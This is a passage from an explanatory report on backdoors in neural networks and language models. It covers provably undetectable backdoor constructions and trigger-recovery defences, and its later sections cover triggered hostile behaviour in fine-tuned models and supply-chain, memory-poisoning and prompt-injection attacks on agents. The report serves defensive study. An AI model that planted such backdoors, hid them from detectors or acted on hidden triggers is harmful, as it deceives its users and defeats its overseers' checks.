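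This backdoor is easy to copy, because subtracting an original input from its altered version gives the key. Keeping the change small also weakens the security guarantee. With 10,000 input coordinates, the attacker can choose a key that changes only 100 of them, but the proof then relies on a lattice problem in about 100 dimensions. The theorem describes what happens as the dimension grows without limit, and it gives no security level for a network of a particular size.

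Goldwasser and colleagues sketch a variant for networks with ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The attacker draws first-layer weights that vary slightly more along a secret sparse direction, meaning one with few non-zero coordinates. Adding a multiple of that direction to an input makes the units respond more strongly and pushes a negative classification to positive, but not the reverse. Detecting this requires deciding whether a cloud of points is spread equally in all directions or slightly more along one hidden sparse direction, which is the sparse PCA problem. Its presumed hardness rests on the planted clique conjecture, which holds that no efficient program can tell a random network of nodes from one in which someone has secretly connected a moderately large group of nodes to one another.

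An undetectable backdoor is not necessarily useful to the attacker. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, report that the key in the cosine construction gives its holder no advantage, because an outsider who has the weights but not the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. They credit this observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. In the signature construction, the key does give its holder an advantage if the original model is robust, because then nobody without the key can find any adversarial example.

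### Why this matters for certifying robustness

Suppose a training method always produces a perfectly robust classifier, with no adversarial examples. If an attacker can plant an undetectable backdoor for this method, there is a second classifier in which every input has an adversarial example, and no efficient test can distinguish the two classifiers.

The theorem also limits any efficient inspector who examines finished models and certifies the robust ones. If the inspector approved 99% of the robust models but only 50% of the backdoored ones, the inspection would be a detector with a gap of 49 percentage points, which the theorem rules out. The inspector must therefore approve both kinds at nearly the same rate. Goldwasser and colleagues stress that this applies to any robust training method, including future ones.

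An inspector who can only query a model cannot certify that it is free of a signature-based backdoor, whatever method was used to train it. For inspectors who can also see the weights, the 2022 proofs cover only networks with one hidden layer of random features, though they still hold when the final layer is trained for robustness.

### Backdoors that unlimited computing power cannot find

The detectors considered so far have limited computing power. Bogdanov and colleagues allow detectors unlimited computing power, for networks whose first layer multiplies the input by a matrix *A* with *m* rows and *n* columns, where *m* is much smaller than *n*. The entries of *A* are drawn independently from a normal distribution, and training never changes them. This layer compresses the input while roughly preserving distances between inputs.

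The attacker picks a secret vector *z* whose *n* entries are all 1 or −1, then draws each row of *A* at random on the condition that its product with *z* is almost zero. As a result,

*A*(*x* + *z*) = *Ax* + *Az* ≈ *Ax*,

so adding *z* to any input leaves the network's output almost unchanged. This payload is unlike a flipped label. It makes two distinct inputs collide, so that the model treats them as nearly identical, and an attacker could use such collisions to produce false matches in a system that compares images. A model's owner could also reveal *z* to prove who had trained it.

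The condition on the rows could leave a statistical trace. For some matrices many vectors would serve as *z*, and for others few. The attacker's procedure produces a matrix with probability proportional to this number, *N*(*A*), multiplied by its honest probability. If *N*(*A*) were the same for every matrix, the backdoored matrices would follow exactly the honest distribution. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that it varies little when *m* is much smaller than *n*, and arrive at a theorem with two terms:

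distance = *Õ*(√(*m*/*n*)),

strength ≥ *Ω̃*(2^(*n*/*m*) / (√(*nm*) · β)).

The distance is the largest gap that any test, however long it runs, can achieve between how often it flags backdoored models and how often it flags honest ones. The strength compares the closest collision that an efficient outsider can find with the one that *z* provides. A strength of 1,000 means that the key-holder's two outputs are 1,000 times closer together than the outsider's. β measures how unevenly the later layers stretch distances. The tildes omit logarithmic factors.

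For a million inputs compressed to a thousand, √(*m*/*n*) is about 0.03, while 2^(*n*/*m*) is 2¹⁰⁰⁰. The backdoor is then very strong and very hard to notice in a single model. But the gap is not zero, and a simple test achieves it up to logarithmic factors. Forcing *Az* towards zero slightly reduces the sum of the squared weights, so the test is to compute that sum. A buyer would need to run it on roughly *n*/*m* models from the same dishonest supplier, about a thousand here, before the pattern became clear.

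The figures are much less impressive for the network that Bogdanov and colleagues trained on small pictures of clothing. It compressed 784 pixels to 256 numbers, so √(*m*/*n*) is 0.57 and 2^(*n*/*m*) is about 8. At this size the theorem guarantees almost nothing, and they present the network only as a proof of concept. They also tested first layers alone, with 100 columns and 10 to 30 rows. The planted vector gave an *Az* hundreds of millions of times shorter than the shortest that three search algorithms found. Backdoors this strong exceed what the closeness theorem allows. Bogdanov and colleagues think that no efficient test would find them, but have not proved it.

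### Writing a backdoor into finished weights

Most networks do not keep a random first layer, because training changes all their weights. An attacker who wants to backdoor a finished network has to edit it. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin did this by hand in 2021. Bogdanov and colleagues describe a 2023 attack that altered the last layer of a face-recognition network so that it could no longer recognize one chosen person, or could not tell two chosen people apart, with hardly any change in overall accuracy. Neither attack came with a proof that a better detector would fail.

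Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, supply such a proof for pretrained image classifiers. Their attack modifies the fully connected layers at the end of the network, where each column *w* of the weight matrix controls one unit of the next layer. To selected columns they add two terms:

*w̃* = *w* + η + ξ*s*.

The vector η is random noise spread over all coordinates. The vector *s* is a secret direction with few non-zero coordinates, and ξ is a random number that determines how strongly the unit responds to *s*. The trigger is a faint pattern over the whole image that produces a signal along *s*. Each layer passes the signal to a secret direction in the next, until it reaches the output for the attacker's chosen class.

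Trained weights follow no known distribution, so Choudhary and colleagues compare the backdoored model with a reference model, which is the original model with only the noise added, *w* + η. They prove that, under certain conditions, this noise does not change the original model's predictions, so the reference has no backdoor and no sound detector should flag it. Telling the backdoored model from the reference means finding the extra variance along *s*, which is the sparse PCA problem.

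| Dataset and network | Clean accuracy, original | Clean accuracy, noise only | Clean accuracy, backdoored | Attack success rate (one attempt per image) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ConvNet | 80.2% | 80.0% | 74.1% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 86.8% | 78.3% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-10, vision transformer | 97.5% | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.6% |
| SVHN, ConvNet | 91.1% | 90.9% | 85.2% | 75.5% |
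| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 94.3% | 94.3% | 85.2% | 80.4% |
| SVHN, vision transformer | 96.9% | 96.9% | 95.5% | 95.5% |

CIFAR-10 contains small photographs of animals and vehicles, and SVHN contains house numbers. On a third dataset of road signs, the average success rate was 61% to 75% and varied widely from run to run. Three published detectors did little better than chance. The rates at which they flagged backdoored and reference models differed by 0.12 on average, while a perfect detector's would differ by 1.

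The table also shows that the noise-only ResNet-18 is as accurate on CIFAR-10 as the original, while the backdoored one is 8.5 points less accurate. A buyer who knew the original's accuracy could often tell the noise-only and backdoored models apart with an ordinary accuracy test, which Choudhary and colleagues did not count as a detector. If the theorem's guarantee applied to networks of this size, no such test could work. The guarantee holds only in the limit of very wide layers, and even there it is weaker than the 2022 definition, because the detector's advantage tends to zero at an unspecified rate. The results for the vision transformers are much closer to what the theorem describes.

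The choice of reference is debatable too. The proof would count a detector that rejected every model with added noise as unsound, because it would reject harmless models. A cautious buyer might still accept such a detector, since honest suppliers have little reason to add noise to their weights.

Two works from 2024 extend the idea to language models. Draguns and colleagues wrote cryptographic circuits into the weights of transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to make the payload impossible to elicit without the trigger. A circuit can do this by applying a one-way function to the prompt and comparing the result with a stored value. Someone who reads the weights can find the stored value but cannot work back to the trigger. Such a backdoor is unelicitable but not necessarily undetectable, because an inspector may still recognise the circuit.

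In 2024, Kalavasis and colleagues hid the circuit itself with indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs a scrambled one came from. Goldwasser and colleagues had considered this tool in 2022 and concluded that its guarantees were not strong enough on their own. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, the 2024 construction requires models without backdoors to contain obfuscated circuits too, so that a backdoored model does not stand out. Ordinary developers do not build models this way, and obfuscation is still far too slow for practical use.

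### Which models and attackers the proofs cover

| Construction | Networks covered | Detectors defeated | Unproved assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | Any classifier | Efficient, queries only | One-way functions exist |
| Cosine features | One hidden layer, random and frozen | Efficient, with all weights | Lattice problems are hard |
| ReLU features | One hidden layer, random and frozen | Efficient, with all weights | Planted clique is hard |
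| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep, with a frozen random first layer | All, up to a small gap | None for hiding; lattice problems for strength |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Pretrained image classifiers | Efficient, with all weights, for very wide layers | Sparse PCA is hard |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Networks that contain obfuscated circuits | Efficient, with all weights | Secure obfuscation exists |

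None of these results establishes white-box undetectability for a language model trained in the ordinary way. The networks of Bogdanov and colleagues can be deep, but their later layers must not stretch or shrink distances too much. This excludes even a standard classifier, which has to compress its final layer to a few classes. They therefore trained a model that produces numerical descriptions of images instead.

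All the constructions also assume an attacker who controls the training or can edit the weights, such as a dishonest supplier or an intruder who replaces the files. Someone who only posts poisoned text on the web could not use them, because that person cannot choose the network's random numbers or insert a circuit. Goldwasser and colleagues doubt that poisoning can produce an undetectable backdoor, because earlier work found that poisoned examples leave statistical traces in a network's internal activity.

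### Whether the hardness assumptions still hold

AI systems made several advances in late 2026 on problems close to these assumptions. In *Now It Can Be Told*, published on 30 November, Aaronson (2026) describes an algorithm that Anthropic's AI found for Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, two lattice problems with extra algebraic structure that underlie new encryption standards. The algorithm runs on a quantum computer in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. Aaronson concludes that these problems no longer count as hard for quantum computers, although the algorithm's constants make it impractical even on a large quantum computer. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026) likewise writes that the algorithm does not break lattice-based cryptography.

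The cosine construction instead assumes that no polynomial-time quantum algorithm finds approximately shortest vectors in arbitrary lattices. A quasi-polynomial algorithm for structured lattices does not contradict this assumption. But the title of Anthropic's paper also refers to "integral lattices", so it matters here how far its result extends beyond the structured problems. If a quasi-polynomial algorithm worked for all lattices, the theorem would still hold formally, but much of the reason to believe that detection is infeasible in practice would be gone. Such an algorithm would further weaken one result of Bogdanov and colleagues, for first layers with a single output, because the strength of that result depends on lattice problems needing close to exponential time. Their closeness theorem would still hold after any such discovery, because it assumes nothing about hardness. Outsiders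 might learn to find collisions as good as the key-holder's, but they still could not tell whether anyone had planted one.

Researchers have also made progress on lattice problems without the extra structure. *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026) gives an algorithm that solves some versions of learning with errors, the problem of recognising noisy linear equations, in time 2^Θ(*n*/ln ln *n*). This is only slightly less than exponential. For *n* = 1,000, ln ln *n* is about 1.9, so ignoring constants, the exponent falls by roughly half.

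In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. The hypothesis held that the logic problem 3-SAT requires exponential time. The backdoor proofs rely on a much weaker assumption, that the problem in question has no polynomial-time algorithm, so a slightly faster exponential search would not break them. However, *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), a derivation that ChatGPT wrote with Smart's prompting, uses a theorem from the refutation to attack structured lattice problems with small noise in less than exponential time. The attack would overtake existing ones only at astronomical sizes, and Smart does not present it as practical.

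Planted clique and sparse PCA are even less affected by the refutation. A quasi-polynomial algorithm for planted clique has been known for decades. The largest group of mutually connected nodes in a purely random network is tiny, so one can search for a slightly larger one by brute force. Sparse PCA also has known algorithms that take less than exponential time, and Choudhary and colleagues cite them as a reason their guarantee cannot be stronger. The refutation therefore contradicts none of the assumptions in the table. It does weaken the informal case for them, which is largely that experts have tried and failed to find fast algorithms.

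A cryptographic construction can fail even if its hardness assumption is true. In *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, Olejnik and Naskrecki (2026) used AI agents to find flaws in eight published constructions, and every flaw was in what the designers had built on top of the hard problem. One common fault was a probability distribution that was not what the designers claimed. White-box undetectable backdoors could have the same fault, since they depend on imitating an honest distribution of weights. A small error in that imitation could make the backdoor detectable even if the lattice problem remains hard.

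### Remedies that do not require detection

A bank that cannot find a backdoor may still be able to prevent or disable it. Goldwasser and colleagues consider verified training, in which the company must prove mathematically that it ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data. The cosine construction tampers only with the random numbers, so the proof must cover those too. The bank could supply them itself, demand a proof that the company drew them properly, or have them generated jointly by several servers, at least one of which must be honest. This would also stop the backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues, which requires the attacker to choose the first layer and *z* together.

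A company needs considerably more computation to prove that it trained a model correctly than to train it. The customer must also be able to specify the training algorithm, so the method works for a bank that only rents computers but not for one that hires the company for its expertise.

Smoothing works on a finished model. Instead of using *h*(*x*), the bank adds random noise to the input many times and averages the outputs. For a model with outputs between −1 and 1 and noise of standard deviation σ, the smoothed model *h*_σ satisfies

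|*h*_σ(*x*) − *h*_σ(*y*)| ≤ (*e*√2/σ) ‖*x* − *y*‖,

however maliciously somebody has built *h*. A small change to the input can therefore no longer cause a large change in the output. The price is accuracy. If the true function changes by at most *L* per unit of distance and there are *d* inputs, smoothing adds an average error of up to 2*L*σ√*d*.

Goldwasser and colleagues give an example in which the model's average error is ε and *L* is at most *d*^(−3/4). Smoothing then at most triples the error, and the output moves by no more than a quarter if the input moves by less than about ε*d*^(1/4)/15. For 10,000 binary inputs and ε = 0.1, that distance is 0.065, while flipping one bit moves the input by 1. At the same ε, the guarantee covers one flipped bit only when there are more than 500 million inputs. This is a worst-case bound, and several smoothed image networks remained accurate in experiments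 by Cohen and colleagues. But an attacker who knows how much noise the bank will add can design a backdoor that uses larger changes. Text poses a further problem because adding a little noise to a word usually produces a different word.

Theoretical work from 2024 by Goldwasser and others describes a way to remove backdoors without detecting them when the correct answers have a known structure. Suppose the true answer *f* is the parity of some subset of the input bits, so that *f*(*x*) = *f*(*x* ⊕ *r*) ⊕ *f*(*r*) for every string *r*, where ⊕ adds bits without carrying. If the model is wrong on 1% of all inputs, the user can pick *r* at random, query the model on *x* ⊕ *r* and on *r*, and combine the answers. Each query on its own is a random input, so any trigger in *x* disappears, and the combined answer is wrong at most 2% of the time for every *x*, including those the attacker prepared.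 Repeating this with fresh random strings and taking a majority vote reduces the error further. The method needs a rule that relates the correct answer for one input to the correct answers for random others, and nobody has such a rule for loan decisions or ordinary language.

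## The case that backdoors taught through data can be recovered

An outsider who can only post poisoned text cannot use the cryptographic constructions and must rely on the training algorithm to learn the backdoor's rule from examples. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that such an attacker gets no cryptographic protection, because if a model can learn the rule from labelled examples, a defender with as many examples can learn it too.

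### Installing a rule means learning it

Kaneko uses the term "verifier" for a function *V* that defines which inputs count as triggers. It equals 1 for every input that should activate the payload and 0 for every other input. If the trigger is a phrase, *V* checks whether the input contains it. A more complex verifier might check sentence structure or writing style. There is then no limit to the number of triggers, so a defender can't block them all one by one and needs *V* itself or a close approximation.

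In Kaneko's definition of poisoning, information about *V* reaches the model only through labels. The attacker draws inputs from some distribution *D*, pairs the triggers with the payload and the other inputs with normal answers, and trains the model on the result. The network's structure, starting weights and random numbers must not depend on *V*. The attacker may choose *D* and may even run the training, but the backdoor has to work on inputs from the same *D*. It must miss at most a share ε₁ of triggers and activate on at most a share ε₀ of other inputs. The second limit is needed because a model that always produced the payload would have a perfect attack success rate without following any rule.

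Now suppose a defender has a fresh set of labelled examples from *D*, as large as the attacker's. The defender can

1. run the attacker's training procedure on these examples,
2. give the resulting model any new input *x*, and
3. classify *x* as a trigger if the payload appears, and as harmless if it does not.

The training procedure uses nothing about *V* except the labels, so it works as well for the defender as for the attacker. The chance that the defender misclassifies an input is at most

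ε₁ Pr[*V*(*x*) = 1] + ε₀ Pr[*V*(*x*) = 0] ≤ max(ε₀, ε₁).

If the backdoor misses 5% of triggers and activates on 2% of other inputs, and half of all inputs are triggers, the defender is wrong 3.5% of the time.

By the same lemma, if no efficient program can learn *V* from labelled examples, no efficient poisoning attack can install *V*, because the attack would itself be such a program. So any rule that an efficient poisoning attack can install is easy enough to reconstruct. This holds even if the rule uses a secret key. If the key is part of the input, a defender who sees the input can read it. If the key is in the weights, the model learned it from the labels, so the lemma still applies.

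To "reconstruct" a backdoor here means only to obtain a program that sorts inputs into triggers and non-triggers. The defender may still have no readable statement of the rule. Kaneko also distinguishes reconstruction from noticing that a model has a backdoor, producing a trigger, and removing the backdoor. A defender who knows the payload hardly needs the lemma, because they can already sort inputs by running the suspect model in isolation and watching for the payload. The limit on attackers is therefore probably more useful than the reconstruction.

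### Experiments on four language models

Kaneko fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B to answer triggers with a fixed hostile sentence. For each model, the defender fine-tuned a fresh copy of the base model to answer yes or no when asked whether an input was a trigger. This task differs slightly from the attacker's, so the experiments go beyond what the lemma proves.

The inputs in the first experiment were lists of 16 whole numbers between 0 and 1,023. A list *x* was a trigger if

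(*w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*₁₆*x*₁₆) mod 1024 ≥ 512,

where only the attacker knew the multipliers *w*. In the easy version one multiplier was 1 and the others were 0, so the rule asked whether the number in one secret position was at least 512. In the hard version all 16 multipliers were random. Recovering them is then a case of learning with rounding, a close relative of the learning with errors problem. About half of all lists are triggers under either version, so guessing gives an accuracy of 50%.

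| Poisoned triggers | Easy rule: attacker | Easy rule: defender | Hard rule: attacker | Hard rule: defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49–52% | 48–54% | 49–51% | 49–51% |
| 100 | 53–62% | 51–59% | 48–51% | 49–51% |
| 1,000 | 68–83% | 67–79% | 49–52% | 50–52% |
| 10,000 | 86–94% | 85–93% | 50–51% | 48–51% |

The figures are accuracies on new lists, with triggers and non-triggers weighted equally, and each range covers the four models. With the hard rule, the attacker's models got 82% to 87% of their training examples right but learned nothing that worked on new ones. Both rules were secret, so secrecy alone does not make a rule hard to recover. 16 numbers are far too few for real cryptographic security. Both sides failed because gradient descent could not find the pattern, and a defender with a specialised lattice algorithm might have done better than the attacker.

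In the second experiment, an input was a trigger only if it contained all of *k* chosen strings, with *k* between 1 and 10. Kaneko looked for the smallest training set that reduced the error to 5%, trying sizes from 30 to 10,000, each about three times the last. Both the attacker and the defender needed more examples as *k* grew. For every *k*, their median requirements were either the same or one step apart, and the attacker never needed more than the defender.

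Kaneko then tried three published attacks whose triggers are much harder to block than a phrase, using 10,000 poisoned triggers for each attack. The table gives averages over the four models, counting one response per input.

| Attack | Trigger | Attack success rate | Payload without trigger | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Killer | Sentence structure | 84% | 12% | 86% | 84% |
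| StyleBkd | Writing style | 76% | 18% | 79% | 80% |
| BITE | Statistical pattern of words | 89% | 9% | 90% | 88% |

These attacks were designed to be hard for particular detectors to find, but a defender with enough labelled examples could still find them.

### How this fits with the impossibility proofs

In the cryptographic constructions, the secret enters the model by some route other than labels, such as the random numbers that the attacker chooses in Goldwasser and colleagues' construction. If an attacker could compute those numbers from labelled examples of a hard rule, the procedure would be an efficient way to learn the rule, which contradicts the assumption that the rule is hard to learn. So the two sets of results are compatible, and which applies depends on the attacker. A dishonest supplier can insert the secret by any route and has no reason to use only labels.

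Kaneko's theorem applies only when the training inputs and later inputs come from the same distribution, so even an outsider may have a little more freedom than it implies. A parity rule, for example, depends on whether the number of 1s in a secret subset of bits is odd. *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* (2023) describes how networks trained by gradient descent struggle to learn parities from random bits but learn them efficiently from inputs that are mostly 0s. An attacker who chose the training inputs could therefore, in principle, install a rule that a defender could not learn by gradient descent from the triggers seen in use. If the labels contain no errors, the defender could still find a parity's subset by solving a system of linear equations, but other rules may have no such shortcut. In *Lilith* (2026), Feng, Su and colleagues taught image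 classifiers a backdoor with one trigger and activated it with others that were absent from the training data.

### Judging one input at a time

A defender may not need the whole rule. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask when a defender can decide whether the input that has just arrived is a trigger. Their attacker is more powerful than Kaneko's and chooses the backdoored function directly. The game uses a class of functions that answer 0 or 1:

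1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, picks an original function *f* from the class and a distribution *D* of inputs.
2. Chance picks the trigger *x*\* from *D*.
3. The attacker picks a backdoored function *f*\* from the class. It must give a different answer from *f* on *x*\*, but may differ from *f* on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f*\* with *x*\*, each half the time, and has to tell which.

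If the attacker could choose the trigger, the defender would have no way to tell which function was the original, because the attacker could take any two functions that differ on a single input and call either one the original.

How well the defender can do depends on the class's VC dimension *d*. This is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines can divide three suitably placed points on a sheet of paper in all eight ways, but no four points in all sixteen, so their VC dimension is 3. With unlimited computing power, the defender's best chance of winning is

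max(½, 1 − Θ(*d*ε)),

where Θ hides a constant factor. The defender almost always wins if ε is much smaller than 1/*d*, and may do no better than guessing if it is much larger.

To win, the defender draws about 1/(5ε) random inputs, labels them with the suspect function and learns a new function from them. At least four times in five, the sample contains no input on which *f* and *f*\* disagree, so the new function imitates *f*. The defender repeats this many times, takes a majority vote on the input being checked, and reports a backdoor if the result differs from the suspect function's output. For *d* = 1,000 and ε = 10⁻⁶, each sample has 200,000 inputs, and with enough votes the defender loses at most about 1.5% of the time. The method needs no examples of triggers, and it works better when triggers are rarer, whereas ordinary testing works worse.

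The learning algorithm behind this guarantee takes exponential time. If an efficient algorithm can learn the class, voting gives an efficient defence too. But Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence exists for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, if one-way functions and secure obfuscation exist. Their attacker starts with a function whose answers look random, reverses its answer on *x*\* alone, and obfuscates the program. The defender cannot find the alteration or work out what the answer should have been. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a companion piece from the Alignment Research Center, notes that circuits are about as expressive as neural networks. Kaneko's attacker cannot use this construction, because nobody can efficiently learn a random-looking function from labelled examples.

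Some classes allow a defence that takes much less computation than learning. A decision tree applies yes-or-no tests to the input until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. If the input bits are random, a leaf after *t* tests receives a share 2^(−*t*) of inputs. If *f* and *f*\* differ on at most a share 2⁻⁶⁰ of inputs, the depths of the leaves that the trigger reaches in the two trees must add up to at least 60, so at least one of those leaves is 30 or more tests deep. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input reaches a leaf that deep with probability at most about one in a million, so a deep leaf is a strong sign of a backdoor. The defender only needs to run the tree once and count the tests. Christiano and colleagues would like similar checks for richer classes but know of few.

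This theory is far from applying to a real language model. A network's VC dimension is similar to its number of parameters, so for 7 billion parameters the guarantee requires ε to be well below 10⁻¹⁰. Networks usually learn from far fewer examples than VC theory predicts, though, and ARC expects the defence to benefit from this too. A more serious problem is that real attackers choose their triggers. According to work cited by Clarke and colleagues, retraining can also copy the backdoor if the new model starts from the same weights, so a careful defender would start from different ones.

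### Where the trigger examples would come from

Kaneko's defender needs examples of triggers, which the theorem assumes are available. In the number-list experiment, ten examples were useless, and a hundred raised the defender's accuracy to 59% at best. If one ordinary input in a million were a trigger, collecting 10,000 triggers would take ten billion inputs. Kaneko accepts that access to the weights alone does not supply such examples, and suggests getting them from staff who attack their own system or from investigations after an incident. But an investigation may produce only one example.

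A defender could also try to generate examples with trigger inversion. Kaneko tested this in the experiment with *k* strings, using an existing method to propose likely triggers and labelling each by whether the suspect model produced the payload. For one or two strings, these examples were as good as correctly labelled ones. For three to eight, the defender needed roughly three times as many. With nine strings, some runs failed even with 10,000 examples, and with ten, most did. But the search targeted a known payload, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model usually does not know the payload.

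Searches for short triggers can work well. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) compares two methods on models with 0.6 to 12 billion parameters. The better one recovered a three-token trigger in 212 of 240 runs, and the other in 87. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), comparing internal activity recovered both parts of a two-part trigger without prior knowledge of either. In another test, prompts that shared only the trigger's topic or only its tone stood out clearly from harmless ones. A defender might use such near misses to work towards real triggers.

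Having the poisoned training set does not solve the problem either. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) shows that without assumptions about the data, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature. If every photograph of a snowplough contains snow, an attacker may have planted the snow as a trigger, or people may simply photograph snowploughs in snow. Khaddaj and colleagues then build a detector whose guarantees depend on the backdoor being the strongest feature in the data, an assumption that an attacker has good reason to violate.

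Without trigger examples, the defender can instead try to remove a backdoor without detecting it. But *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) points out that this is only worthwhile if it takes fewer resources than training a clean model from scratch. No method can achieve this for every distribution of inputs, so the paper's guarantees cover only certain well-behaved ones.

### Rules that a model reads or infers

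Poison can state the rule in ordinary prose instead of giving labelled examples, as some of the documents in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* do. Kaneko's lemma does not cover these documents, because prose can contain information that nobody could efficiently extract from labels. For instance, an attacker could write out the 16 secret multipliers of the hard rule. This would be a doubtful way to hide anything, because the model would still have to do the arithmetic on every input, and an auditor might get it to repeat the multipliers. If the stated rule is simple, a defender with enough labelled triggers can learn it however it got into the model. But the defender may need more labelled triggers than the attacker used, since the attacker may have used none.

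A model can also infer a rule that appears nowhere in its training data. Betley and colleagues introduced the term "inductive backdoor" for this in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025). They trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second film. When told the year was 1984, when the first film takes place, the model adopted the murderous goals of that film's Terminator. The training data contained no example of the payload, so a defender with "as many trigger examples as the attacker" would have none. The rule came from what the model had already learned about the films, whereas Kaneko's theorem requires the starting weights to be independent of the rule.

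A trigger can arise without anyone choosing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no harmful or hostile answers to a standard set of general questions. When the team reworded the questions to mention the sea or fishing, the model gave such answers 8.7% of the time for one question and 4.3% for another, though none of the training examples was a conversation about the sea. In a second experiment, 20% of the training data was insecure program code. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers 22.3% of the time when the prompt asked for answers formatted as code, and less than 0.4% of the time otherwise.

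Such a backdoor does not fit Kaneko's definitions well. There is no verifier until training has finished, and one response is not enough to tell whether an input is a trigger. If the payload appears in 4.3% of responses, an auditor would need about 70 responses to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Clean data can strengthen an inferred rule too, as it did in the experiment with German answers. Betley and colleagues had found that training GPT-4.1 on obsolete bird names made it behave as if it lived in the 19th century. Clarke and colleagues attached a user's first name to 600 requests answered with obsolete bird names, and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on them. The model adopted the 19th-century persona in 8.1% of its answers to general questions that mentioned the name. When they added 20,000 examples in which other users received current bird names, the figure rose to 71.9%. The persona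 remained rare when the question mentioned other names. The language model that graded the answers was lenient, but that can hardly explain such a large difference.

Rerunning the attacker's procedure therefore requires the clean data as well as the poison. A developer who has kept both can only produce a second model with the same hidden rule, and still has to guess which inputs to try. A model's ability to infer rules may help. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), language models fine-tuned on scattered hints about a hidden fact could often state the fact when asked, and GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5.

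## The case that attackers have easier routes than poisoning web data

Many security professionals think that poisoning web text is one of the least attractive ways to attack AI. Someone who wants to backdoor a frontier model (one of the most capable available) by posting text online has to hope that the developer collects the text, that the filters let it through, that the backdoor survives later training, and that the trigger eventually reaches a victim who uses that model. If each step had an even chance of success, the whole attack would work about 6% of the time. The attacker would also have to wait months for the model's release and could not test the backdoor before then. Someone who publishes a tampered copy of an existing model can test it first and may have a victim the same day.

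### Attacks that need no poisoned web text

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) separates backdoors in a model's weights from several attacks that people often confuse with them. Any of these attacks can lead an agent to send a private file to a stranger, but they need different remedies.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | When the harm starts | What removes the cause |
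|---|---|---|---|
| Tampered checkpoint | The weights of a published model | When the trigger appears | Replacing the model |
| Poisoned fine-tuning set | Examples that someone else trains on | When the trigger appears, after training | Training again on clean examples |
| Malicious code in a model package | The files that load or configure the model | When the user loads the model | Deleting the files and cleaning the computer |
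| Poisoned memory or plugin | Stored text or add-on software | When the agent next uses it | Deleting the stored text or plugin |
| Prompt injection | A page, email or document | While the agent reads it | Removing the text |

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights. Only the first two attacks produce a learned backdoor. Matsuoka also points out that a company that runs a model for its customers can keep their prompts without a backdoor, and that a model on a computer with no network connection cannot send anything out, whatever its weights contain.

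Attackers can put malicious code in a model download because it usually includes a configuration file, and sometimes program code, along with the weights. Some file formats for weights can also carry instructions that run when a program opens them. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated remote code execution in HuggingFace transformers via config injection* describes a flaw in the standard software for loading open-weight models. By changing one field in the configuration file, an attacker could run any program on the computer of whoever loaded the model, even if that person had switched off the option to run a model's own code. The flaw affected versions released between August 2025 and March 2026, on computers that also had a certain add-on package. The attack needs no trigger and takes effect before the model answers any questions. But because it is ordinary code, malware scanners can look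 for it. Microsoft explained in February 2026 that these scanners do not find a rule that a model has learned.

Attackers can also combine the two kinds of attack. In *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026), malicious code in a model package searches a company's training data for secrets such as passwords while the company fine-tunes the model on its own machines. The code then trains the model to reveal those secrets in response to a trigger. The attacker does not have to tamper with the original weights or know in advance what the secrets look like.

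Prompt injection leaves the model unchanged, so the attack ends when the hostile text is gone, unless the agent has saved some of it. Microsoft calls planting instructions or false facts in an assistant's long-term memory, where they influence later conversations, "memory poisoning". To the user this resembles a backdoor, but replacing the model would not remove the planted text.

Hostile text can also spread between agents if it persuades them to forward it. Matsuoka illustrates this with invented numbers for two classes of agents that exchange messages. Within either class alone, an affected agent passes the text to fewer than one other on average, so the spread would die out. When the classes also pass it to each other, the number of newly affected agents grows by a factor of 1.092 per round, or about 2.4 times over ten rounds. Isolating the agents from outside messages and limiting what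 they can store reduces the per-round factor to 0.381, so the spread dies out.

### A checkpoint that hijacks coding agents

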